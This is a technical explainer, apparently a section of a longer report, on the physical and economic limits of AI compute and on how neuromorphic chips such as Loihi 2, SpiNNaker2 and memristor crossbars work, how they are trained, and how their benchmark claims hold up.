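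A multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, so the paper divides its 4-bit estimate by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 manages 1.4 × 10¹², so a 207-fold improvement is possible on this estimate. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The paper also cites a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take until the mid-2040s, and even a 40-fold gain would take until about 2037.

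The estimate leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data from memory, so real systems could stop improving earlier. It also excludes reversible, analogue and in-memory computing, any of which might exceed the estimated limit.

### Electricity, memory chips and money

The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Their average power use would rise from 55 to 108 gigawatts. The world can generate this much, but a large AI data centre needs a city's worth of power at a single site, and connecting it to the grid can take longer than building it. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis site while it waited for more power from the grid.

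The price of electricity matters less than its availability. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A company that buys chips at that price can afford to pay well above the usual rate for power.

Memory chips are scarce as well. Lemieux and Overton report that factories have switched to the stacked memory that AI accelerators use, and that the price of ordinary DDR5 memory rose fivefold between September 2025 and August 2026. They estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend $700 billion in 2026. Spending on that scale can continue only if AI revenue grows enough to justify it or investors keep believing that it will.

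### Ways to do more with the same hardware

One remedy is to use fewer bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has 16 codes for values from −6 to 6. Its positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.3, dividing it by a scale factor of 0.05 gives 6. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2. Multiplying by the scale factor then gives 0.10 instead of the original 0.12.

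Neural networks tolerate such errors well, though Lemieux and Overton show that narrow formats can slightly reduce accuracy. Counting the scale factor, each weight takes 4.5 bits instead of 16, so the energy needed to fetch it drops from 187 pJ to about 53 pJ. Little further saving is possible this way, because going from four bits to one would reduce the energy by at most another factor of four.

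Stacked memory puts layers of DRAM beside the processor, connected by many short wires. The H200 has the same generation of processor as the H100, but newer stacks raised its memory from 80 to 141 gigabytes and its bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes per second, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). The stacks have to sit along the processor's edge, which limits how many fit. Memory further away can hold more but uses more energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues compare 40 gigabytes of stacked memory at 13 picojoules per bit with 640 gigabytes of remote memory at 24 picojoules per bit.

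Better algorithms may matter more than either. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. One such improvement is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, although all of them still have to be held in memory.

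Prices have fallen even faster at times. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which came close to GPT-4 on many tests. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the computation itself may not have become 200 times cheaper.

### What could bind before 2030?

A rough calculation shows the scale at which power would start to limit training. Accelerators use 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). At 60%, a 1-gigawatt data centre can run about 860,000 H100s at 700 watts each. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days of training.

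A run 100 times as large would need 100 gigawatts of H100s, nearly twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. But if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips in 2030 will be about eight times as efficient as the H100 was in 2022, and 13 gigawatts will be enough. At $30,000 each, the accelerators would cost about $330 billion, nearly half of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. Such a run is physically possible, but one company would struggle to pay for it.

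Text would run out sooner. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so this run would need about 1,000 trillion tokens. In 2024, Epoch estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Developers would have to add images, video or model-written text, or rely more on reinforcement learning.

Power density and data movement impose physical limits that already make chips slower and more expensive to run. CMOS efficiency also has a physical ceiling, but it probably won't hold chips back before 2030. Limited supplies of electricity, memory chips and capital are economic constraints, which more construction and revenue would ease. They already slow expansion, and together with the shortage of text they could end the rapid growth of training runs by 2030. Progress could continue even then. Epoch estimates that the computation needed for a given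 result halves every eight months. If that held from 2026 to 2030, the same hardware would achieve what now takes 64 times as much computation.

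## How do neuromorphic chips work?

Neuromorphic chips borrow three features from the brain: neurons that send signals only when something happens, memory beside the circuits that use it, and connections that change on the chip as it learns. Designs combine these to different degrees, and some have only one. The field started from the more radical idea of using the physics of a transistor to imitate a neuron directly.

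### Computing with the physics of a transistor

Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) points out that digital chips of the time switched about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation. Designers treat each transistor as an on-off switch, so they need thousands of them for something as simple as multiplication. Mead thought this left useful physics unused, because a single transistor already computes a smooth function of its voltages.

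At low voltages, a transistor's current depends on how many electrons have enough thermal energy to cross a barrier. Raising the voltage on the gate, the transistor's control terminal, lowers the barrier, and each equal step in voltage multiplies the current by the same factor. Digital designers call this region "off" and the current "leakage", which is what ended Dennard scaling. The current through a population of ion channels in a nerve membrane also rises exponentially with voltage, so a few transistors working in this region can imitate a synapse quite well. Addition needs little more than a wire, since currents flowing into the same wire combine, and a capacitor sums current over time by storing the charge.

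Misha Mahowald, who worked with Mead, used these effects to build a silicon retina. Resistive links join each pixel to its six neighbours, so the voltage at any point in the network settles at an average of the surrounding light, with nearby pixels counting most. Each pixel outputs the difference between its own light and that average, so evenly lit areas give almost no output and edges stand out, much as in a real retina.

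No two transistors are exactly alike, and the circuit was so sensitive to the differences that the retina produced a random pattern under uniform light instead of a blank one. A later version stored a correction for each pixel as charge on a floating gate, a piece of conductor surrounded by insulator. Ultraviolet light let charge leak on or off the gate until the pixels gave matching outputs. Mead regarded this as a simple form of learning and argued that analogue systems need something like it to work at all.

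### The spiking neuron

Most later chips use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple model that Beniaguev's group could match with a single hidden unit. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe it with this equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest is its value when nothing is happening, I is the input current and R is the membrane's resistance. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second is the push from the input. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. With a constant input, a neuron that starts at rest follows this curve:

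V − V_rest = RI × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

With τ = 20 ms, RI = 20 mV and a threshold 15 mV above rest, the neuron fires when 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) reaches 15, so e^(−t/20) = 0.25 and t = 20 × ln 4, or about 27.7 ms. The voltage then resets to rest and climbs again, so this input produces about 36 spikes per second. Doubling RI to 40 mV shortens the interval between spikes to 9.4 ms and gives about 106 spikes per second. If RI is below 15 mV, the leak balances the input before the voltage reaches the threshold, and the neuron never fires.

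A digital chip does this in small time steps. With steps of 1 ms, it multiplies the voltage above rest by 0.951, adds 0.975 mV for the input and checks whether the result has reached the threshold. The neuron spikes at step 28. In a network, the input current comes from other neurons' spikes. Each spike adds an amount set by the weight of the connection, and that contribution then fades.

### Sending a spike

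A chip has no room for a separate wire between every pair of connected neurons, so its neurons share a network that carries messages. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a small packet containing an address. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) describes how Intel's first Loihi chip sends such packets between its cores, with an addressing scheme that extends to 16,384 chips.

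On the receiving core, the address selects a list of weights, for example 0.5 for neuron 3 and −0.2 for neuron 40. The core adds each weight to its neuron's input, and the neurons use the totals in the next time step, as *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) explains. The core doesn't have to multiply the weights by the input, because a simple spike is either present or absent.

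Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to each of 1,000 others, giving a million weights. A GPU would normally use every weight, including those whose input is zero. If only 20 neurons fire in a time step, an event-driven chip reads 20,000 weights and does 20,000 additions. But a spiking network usually needs many time steps to produce an answer. After 50 steps at this rate, the chip has done a million additions, as many as the multiplications the GPU does in one pass. Additions take less energy than multiplications, but the chip's advantage depends on few neurons firing and the network needing few time steps.

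Loihi 2, the successor to Loihi, can also attach a value of up to 32 bits to a spike, so a message carries that value as well as an address. The main part of the original idea that remains is that zeros don't have to be sent. Some conventional chips work this way too. Mead notes that Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, uses event-driven messages.

Keeping data close to the neurons that use it also saves energy. Each core of the first Loihi has 2 megabits of its own memory for the connections and state of its 1,024 neurons, so it rarely needs data from far away. The drawback is that each chip has limited capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Loihi 2 has up to 120 million synapses per chip. At one weight per synapse, the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier would need nearly 600 chips.

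### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Even in these cores, a weight has to travel a short distance from memory to an adder. A crossbar avoids this because the device that stores the weight also does the multiplication. It relies on two circuit laws. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is its conductance times the voltage across it, I = GV. Conductance is the inverse of resistance and is measured in siemens (S). By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a wire add up.

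Input voltages drive the rows, and an amplifier at the end of each column holds the column near zero volts while measuring its current. The current in column j is:

I_j = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + …

In a grid of two rows and two columns, the first row might receive 0.2 V and have conductances of 10 and 20 µS, while the second receives 0.1 V and has conductances of 30 and 40 µS.

Column 1: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 µA

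Column 2: 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 µA

The four multiplications and two additions happen together as soon as the currents settle. In an ideal grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a million multiplications would happen in the same way.

The resistors are often memristors, devices whose resistance changes under a strong enough voltage and then stays at the new value without power. Conductance can't be negative, so designers represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. A weight of −20 µS could be 10 µS on the positive side and 30 µS on the negative side. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the pair also cancels equal changes in the two conductances. If both lose 1 µS, the difference is still −20 µS. But if both lose 10%, they become 9 and 27 µS and the weight shrinks to −18 µS, so pairing doesn't cancel every shared change.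 It also doubles the number of devices.

Current can also leak through neighbouring devices along unintended routes ("sneak paths") and corrupt the result. A transistor at each junction blocks them but takes up more area.

### Errors, and the cost of leaving the analogue world

Suppose the 30 µS device in the example comes out at 33 µS. The first column then gives 5.3 µA instead of 5, an error of 6%. Such errors have several sources. Devices differ, the same device responds differently each time the chip programs it, and its conductance can drift afterwards. Random noise adds to every reading. The wires have resistance, so devices at the far end of a row receive slightly less voltage. *MemIntelli* (2025), a framework for simulating these arrays, models the spread in conductance as a lognormal distribution, in which errors are proportional to the value.

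To program an analogue weight accurately, the equipment reads the memristor, adjusts it slightly and repeats until the value is close enough. This is slow, and memristors wear out after a limited number of changes.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network trained in software loses accuracy when engineers load it onto an analogue chip, because the weights in the devices differ from the intended ones. Engineers have to train or at least fine-tune the network on the particular chip that will run it, and may have to repeat this as the weights drift. The learned solution is then tied to one physical device, which is called "mortal computation", and engineers lose the exact copying that helped conventional hardware take the lead.

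Errors also build up from layer to layer, because an analogue signal picks up more noise at each stage, while a digital circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step. Mead concluded that a practical analogue network would have to restore its signals after every few layers. One way is to convert them to digital form with an analogue-to-digital converter.

Ulmann and colleagues report that analogue-to-digital conversion can take more energy and area than the analogue computation itself, a problem they call the "ADC wall". For example, a column of 256 devices, each with 16 levels and an input that is either on or off, can produce any sum from 0 to 3,840, so reading it exactly takes a 12-bit converter. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes the choice between one converter per column, which is fast, and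 a shared converter, which saves area and power but is slower because it reads the columns in turn.

Designers can often use a coarser converter, because the devices aren't accurate enough to justify 12 bits. They can also split a precise weight across several imprecise devices. A weight of 200, for instance, is 12 × 16 + 8, so a device in one column can store the 12 and a device in another can store the 8. The chip multiplies the first column's result by 16 and adds the second column's result. This improves accuracy but requires more devices and more conversions.

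### Digital, analogue and memristor designs

The best-known neuromorphic chips are mostly digital. Their builders accept higher energy use than analogue circuits would need in exchange for exact, repeatable results and the ability to use standard chip factories. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025) names low power as the main benefit of analogue designs and suggests that combining analogue and digital circuits can sometimes give the benefits of both.

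| Design | What computes the neuron or sum | Where the weights are | Learning on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM) | Digital neuron circuits | Memory in each core | No |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital cores with programmable neurons | Memory in each core | Yes, with local rules |
| SpiNNaker2 | Many small digital processors running software | Mostly memory near each processor | Yes, in software |
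| BrainScaleS-2 | Analogue neuron circuits | Beside each synapse circuit | Yes |
| Memristor crossbar | Currents through the devices | The devices' conductances | Possible, but repeated writing wears the devices |

IBM introduced the TrueNorth chip in 2014. Engineers have to train a network elsewhere and then load its weights onto the chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists TrueNorth as end-of-life. Loihi 2 is more flexible because users can define how each neuron behaves by writing short programs with arithmetic and branching (*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, 2026).

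SpiNNaker2 is closest to an ordinary computer, because its processors can run almost any neuron model. Its designers say it can run neuromorphic models, deep networks and mixtures of the two (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*).

BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, is much closer to what Mead had in mind. Its neurons are analogue circuits in which the voltage on a capacitor obeys an equation like the one above, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the voltage step by step. The circuits run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so the neuron that took 27.7 ms to fire would take about 28 microseconds. The spikes still travel between neurons as digital messages.

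### Training a spiking network

Most networks that run on neuromorphic chips were trained on a GPU. Training them with backpropagation is difficult because the method relies on small changes in a weight producing small changes in the output, and a neuron either spikes or doesn't. Suppose a neuron's voltage peaks at 14 mV and its threshold is 15 mV. If a slightly larger weight raises the peak to 14.1 mV, the neuron still doesn't fire and the network's error stays the same. The output is a step function of voltage, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies slopes from layer to layer, so a zero at one neuron eliminates the error signal that would pass through it to earlier weights.

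A surrogate gradient gets round this by using two different functions. On the forward pass, the neuron spikes as usual. On the backward pass, the training program pretends that the output rose smoothly and uses the slope of that smooth curve. *Fractional-order Spiking Neural Network* (2025) gives one common choice, based on the S-shaped sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

surrogate slope = κ × σ(κx) × (1 − σ(κx))

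Here x is the voltage minus the threshold, and κ sets how narrow the curve is. If the threshold is 1 and κ is 5, the slope is 1.25 at the threshold, 0.98 at a voltage of 0.8 and only 0.03 at zero. Neurons that nearly or barely fired therefore receive most of the correction.

Training works even with a deliberately wrong slope. Neftci and colleagues found that researchers had succeeded with many different surrogate curves, so the exact shape doesn't seem to matter much. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) partly explains why training still works. If a neuron fires at random with a probability that rises smoothly with voltage, that probability has a real slope, and the surrogate can match it. The method therefore has a firmer basis for noisy neurons than for deterministic ones.

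Silent neurons still make training difficult. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) shows that a surrogate gradient lets the error pass back through a silent neuron, but a weight still changes only if a spike arrives through it. The method also uses a lot of memory. It treats each time step as another layer, so the GPU has to store every neuron's state at every step until the error comes back, which means 1,000 copies for 1,000 time steps.

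Another approach is to convert an ordinary network. Engineers train it as usual, copy the weights and let firing rates represent the original outputs. A neuron whose output was 0.3 should then fire in 30 of 100 time steps. This lets engineers use existing methods for training deep networks, but precise outputs require many time steps. With only 10 steps, the firing rate can change only in increments of 0.1. More steps improve accuracy but add spikes and delay, which reduces the energy saving. A network can carry more information per spike by using exact timing, but some training methods for this require every neuron to fire exactly once, even those that would save energy by staying silent.

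### Learning on the chip

A chip can also learn with a local rule, one that uses only information available at the connection itself. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. It strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. If Δt is the time of the receiver's spike minus the time of the sender's, the change in weight is:

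Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the spikes must be. With A₊ = 0.01 and τ₊ = 20 ms, the connection's weight increases by 0.0061 if the sender fires 10 ms before the receiver, but by only 0.0005 if it fires 60 ms before. The rule is a version of Hebb's idea with timing added.

The chip can store a trace for each neuron instead of every spike time. A trace is a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays exponentially. When the receiving neuron fires, the sender's trace determines how much the connection between them strengthens. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) gives the general form of Loihi's learning rules, in which each change is a sum of products of traces, spikes and constants. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP)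 is one of many rules that fit this form.

STDP detects which spikes tend to come before others, but it has no information about whether the network's answer was right. Suppose a network labels a picture of a cat as a dog. The connections that helped the "dog" neuron fire delivered their spikes just before it fired, so STDP strengthens them and reinforces the mistake.

A three-factor rule adds another signal, such as a reward, that multiplies the change in a connection's strength. A wrong answer can then weaken the connections that led to it. But if every neuron receives the same reward signal, a wrong answer also weakens active connections that supported the right one. *Bio-realistic Neural Network Implementation on Loihi 2 with Izhikevich Neurons* (2023) reports that Loihi 2 can send a separate signal to each receiving neuron, but this helps only if something computes what each signal should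 be.

Backpropagation does exactly that, and a small enough step in the direction it gives will reduce the error on the current example. But it needs the weights of later layers and a record of earlier activity, which a local rule can't access.

Feedback alignment is one method that tries to keep part of this benefit. It sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead of the real ones, and the forward weights gradually adjust so that the random feedback becomes useful. Neftci and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on some benchmarks, but this doesn't show it would work for a large language model. The hardware also limits training. *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2021) found that low precision, restricted connections between cores and the fixed form of the learning rule made it hard to train several layers on Loihi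 from labelled examples.

A crossbar can carry errors backwards through the same weights it multiplies by in the forward direction, because resistors, unlike most synapses, conduct both ways. In the two-by-two example, applying 0.1 V to both columns produces currents of 3 and 7 µA on the rows. Mead sketched a chip that would train this way but called the idea quite speculative. Ulmann and colleagues think ordinary backpropagation is a poor fit for analogue hardware, because mismatched devices distort the gradients and extra converters bring back the ADC wall.

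They prefer methods such as equilibrium propagation, which works on circuits that settle into a state of minimum energy. The circuit settles once with its outputs free, then again while a weak force nudges them towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. Because both measurements use the same imperfect devices, the method accounts for their imperfections. It also doesn't need to send a separate error signal back through the circuit.

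### Should the hardware copy the brain at all?

*The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers should be wary of copying the brain closely. The brain computes with ions and chemicals in wet tissue, while chips compute with electrons in solids. These systems differ in speed, noise and how easily they can use three dimensions. The brain's design evolved to suit its materials, so there is no reason to expect it to be best for silicon.

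They regard the silicon retina as a good translation because transistors naturally produce the logarithmic response to light that it needed. They think later work often went wrong by turning biology into an idealised mathematical model and then forcing hardware to match it. The crossbar is a fair example. Each memristor behaves in complicated ways, and engineers add transistors, paired devices, repeated programming and converters to make it act like a perfect multiplier.

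Spikes may be another case. An axon is a poor conductor that has to regenerate its signal along the way, and an all-or-nothing pulse survives this well. A digital chip can reliably send a whole number, as Loihi 2 does with its graded spikes. Sending signals only when there is something to report makes sense in both brains and chips, because moving information takes energy.

The argument doesn't apply to machines meant to simulate the brain for neuroscience, since they need to copy it closely. It is also easier to use in hindsight than in advance, because Laydevant and colleagues want engineers to borrow only the principles of intelligence that work on any physical hardware, but leave neuroscientists to identify them. Mead gave similar advice in 1990, warning that engineers "end up making a mess" when they fight the natural behaviour of their devices.

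## What have neuromorphic systems achieved?

Some neuromorphic machines can now hold more than a billion artificial neurons, but the clearest successes are small tasks, such as removing noise from audio using very little power. Researchers have also run a language model on neuromorphic chips, though it was tiny and not very good. The much larger "spiking" language models run on GPUs.

### The largest machines

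In early 2024, Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The machine is the size of a microwave oven and contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it has a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Sandia's *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes a second large machine there, which arrived in early 2025 and uses SpiNNaker2 chips. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey, which contains 960 of the university's own Darwin 3 chips, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025).

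| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | About 110 | Up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | Over 2 billion | About 50 | About 2,000 W in typical use |
| SpiNNaker2 at Sandia | 1,152 | 175 million | – | – |

eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes plans for a bigger SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden. Its first half would have up to 5 billion neurons.

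These neuron counts are capacities, and a real network may use only a small part of them. Sandia's researchers simulated a fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. Based on Hala Point's figures, 12 chips should hold 12 million neurons and 1.3 billion synapses, so the simulation used about 1% of the neuron capacity and 4% of the synapse capacity. The fly brain's wiring is irregular, and each core has limited memory for the connections into and out of a neuron.

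Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to an owl's, and Zhejiang University compares Darwin Monkey's to a macaque's, although a macaque has more, about 6 billion. Neither comparison measures ability. The artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones, and each has far fewer connections than the roughly 7,000 of a cortical neuron. More importantly, someone has to find useful strengths for those connections. Hala Point can do nothing until someone programs or trains it, whereas a fly can land on a ceiling and find a mate with its 140,000 neurons.

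In *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, Sandia National Laboratories researcher Brad Aimone argues that more neurons allow more complex calculations, and that in both brains and AI "bigger is far better". But larger language models improved because developers already had a training method that could use the extra size. Neuromorphic engineers don't yet have a training method that works as well on their chips.

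### What Hala Point's efficiency figure means

Intel says Hala Point can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, and over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, when it runs conventional deep networks. An H100's theoretical peak is about 2.8 trillion per watt.

According to the small print, Intel measured this by feeding random noise to a test network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons. Intel had removed 90% of the connections, and only 10% of the neurons were active at a time, so the test needed only about 1% of the full network's multiplications.

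Intel also says the machine can process about 380 trillion synapses per second. Even if each one counts as a multiplication and an addition, that is less than 0.8 quadrillion operations per second, so the 20 quadrillion figure almost certainly includes operations that the chips skipped. If it includes all the skipped operations, the chips performed about 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt.

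Skipping useless work does improve efficiency, and Hala Point reached its figure without the batching that a GPU needs to approach its peak performance. But the test used random noise, which has no right answer, so it can't show whether a useful network would still be accurate after losing nine tenths of its connections.

### Sound, video and control

Neuromorphic chips have the best chance of beating conventional chips when data arrive continuously, little changes from one moment to the next and a result is needed quickly. In ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons*, Mike Davies, who heads Intel's neuromorphic lab, gives the example of video, where the chip doesn't have to reprocess pixels that haven't changed.

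Intel's researchers tested this with PilotNet, a network that works out a car's steering angle from a dashboard camera. They compared Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices, and reported gains of "orders of magnitude" on video and audio tasks. They measured these gains in energy multiplied by delay, so a chip that is 10 times as fast and uses a tenth of the energy shows a 100-fold gain.

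*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports the energy used to remove noise from audio in real time, with a new step every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used about 1.1 millijoules per step. The Jetson used 36.5 when it processed one step at a time, but only 3.7 when it processed ten together, which reduced Loihi's advantage from 32-fold to about threefold. Collecting ten steps takes 80 milliseconds, a delay that is acceptable for recordings but inconvenient in a hearing aid. The Jetson also used 32-bit arithmetic while Loihi used 8-bit weights, so a better-optimised Jetson program might narrow the gap further.

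One of the best demonstrations of neuromorphic control is a small drone that Paredes-Vallés and colleagues at Delft University of Technology described in 2024. A first-generation Loihi chip processed images from an event camera, which reports only changes in brightness, and steered the drone. Running the network took 7 to 12 milliwatts, but the chip drew 940 milliwatts when idle, so a more efficient network would make almost no difference to battery life.

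Spiking controllers can probably match conventional ones on simple tasks. Hunter, Shuvo and Roy (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control*, trained both kinds to operate a simulated two-legged walker. With the largest networks, seven of ten spiking controllers solved the task, compared with eight of ten conventional ones. The difference was not statistically significant at any network size, though with ten runs of each, only a large difference would have been detectable. Both kinds ran on an ordinary computer, where training took an average of 61 minutes for the spiking controllers and 21 for the conventional ones. The study did not compare energy use.

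### Optimisation and scientific computing

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best of many possible combinations, such as a delivery route or a timetable. On a neuromorphic chip, each neuron can represent one yes-or-no choice, with negative connections between choices that conflict. The neurons keep changing until they settle into a good combination.

Intel claims that its Loihi systems can solve optimisation problems and run AI models with 100 times less energy than conventional CPUs and GPUs, and up to 50 times faster. These figures are the company's best cases. The advantage depends heavily on the problem, the quality of the competing program and how good the answer has to be, because a solver that accepts a slightly worse answer can stop much sooner.

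In early work, Sandia is exploring the use of its SpiNNaker2 machine for physics calculations, such as how heat spreads. One way to calculate this is to follow many imaginary particles as they wander at random through a material. The particles don't affect one another, so thousands of small processors can each follow a few. SpiNNaker2 chips also have circuits that turn electrical noise into random numbers, which this method needs.

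The fruit fly simulation produced a clearer result, running over 100 times faster on Loihi 2 than on conventional hardware. The advantage was largest when few neurons were active. The speedup is useful to neuroscientists, who need to simulate irregular, mostly inactive networks whether or not such networks prove useful for AI.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a model with 370 million parameters on 24 chips. They chose a design that suits the hardware. Every weight in a given table is −c, 0 or c, where c is a constant, so the chip only has to add or subtract the inputs and then scale the result. The model also replaces attention with a fixed-size summary that it updates after each token, so its energy use per token stays the same however long the text gets.

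They compared it with models running on a Jetson Orin Nano and an H100, processing one request at a time. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| System | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.41 J | 3.7 mJ |
| H100, same model | 13–14 | 9.8–10.1 J | 0.9–6.1 mJ |
| H100, transformer of the same size | 21–23 | 5.5–8.2 J | 3.8–11.3 mJ |
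| Jetson, Qwen transformer with 500 million parameters | 13–15 | 0.8–1.2 J | 4.4–17.9 mJ |

Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as the Jetson to write a token, and about a twenty-fifth as much as the H100 running the same model. But the H100 wrote only 13 tokens per second, which is extremely slow for that chip. Its memory can deliver the model's 370 million 16-bit weights in about 0.2 milliseconds, fast enough for roughly 4,500 tokens per second. The program was probably spending nearly all its time on software overhead, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a GPU can do. When the H100 read a text of 16,000 tokens, which gave it enough work to do in parallel, it used about a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

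The Loihi figures also make the system look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back again. The last of these layers would need seven more chips. Abreu and colleagues had estimated 0.059 joules per written token from tests on one chip, but the 24-chip system used seven times that. They expect further optimisation to close much of the gap.

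The model itself is weak, averaging about 40% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33% and the Qwen model scored 51%. The model's scores come from a GPU version that used Loihi's number format.

An earlier test on a SpiNNaker2 chip showed a similar pattern. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) reports that the chip was more energy-efficient than a GPU for a single request, but that GPUs tend to be more efficient with larger batches. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of DeepSeek that can reason and solve mathematical problems. The university's announcement doesn't include test scores or the energy used per answer.

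### SpikingBrain runs on GPUs

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, both far larger than the one on Loihi 2. They made both by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, and training it on about 150 billion more tokens. They trained the models on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX and did not test either on a neuromorphic chip. The smaller model scored 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-7B.

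SpikingBrain's widely quoted speed-up comes from a kind of attention that needs less computation, not from spikes. The smaller SpikingBrain model started answering a prompt of 1 million tokens 26.5 times sooner than Qwen did. Pan and colleagues couldn't run Qwen on a prompt of 4 million tokens, so they extrapolated to estimate a speed-up of over 100 times at that length.

The spikes come in when the program converts each neuron's output into a whole number of spikes, 1.13 on average. Pan and colleagues assume that an event-driven chip would need one 8-bit addition per spike, at 0.03 picojoules each:

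1.13 × 0.03 = 0.034 pJ

A conventional 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 pJ on the same 45-nanometre technology, so Pan and colleagues report a saving of 97.7%. Most of this comes from using 8-bit numbers. Conventional 8-bit arithmetic takes 0.23 pJ, which reduces the saving to 85.2%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate assumes idealised hardware, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes the next version, calls the energy reduction "theoretical".

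The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weights. At the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit, fetching one 8-bit weight takes 93 pJ, far more than any saving on the arithmetic. Spikes could reduce this a little, because 18.4% of the inputs to SpikingBrain's weight tables are silent and a chip could skip fetching their weights. For a single user, that would cut the total energy for fetching and arithmetic by about 19% instead of 85%. With many users in a batch, an input would rarely be silent for all of them, so most of this saving would disappear.

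### When do spikes save energy?

Keeping the weights on the chip makes fetching much cheaper, but it still matters. Suppose each connection carries n spikes while the network processes one input. With Pan and colleagues' figures, spikes save energy on the arithmetic as long as n is below 0.23/0.03, or about 7.7. Fetching 8 bits from a small on-chip memory takes roughly 1.25 pJ in the same generation of technology. If the chip fetches the weight again for every spike, the condition becomes:

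n × (0.03 + 1.25) < 0.23 + 1.25

So n has to be below about 1.16. In a network that runs for six time steps, neurons would have to stay silent more than 80% of the time. They would have to be silent even more often to match a conventional chip that reuses each weight for several inputs.

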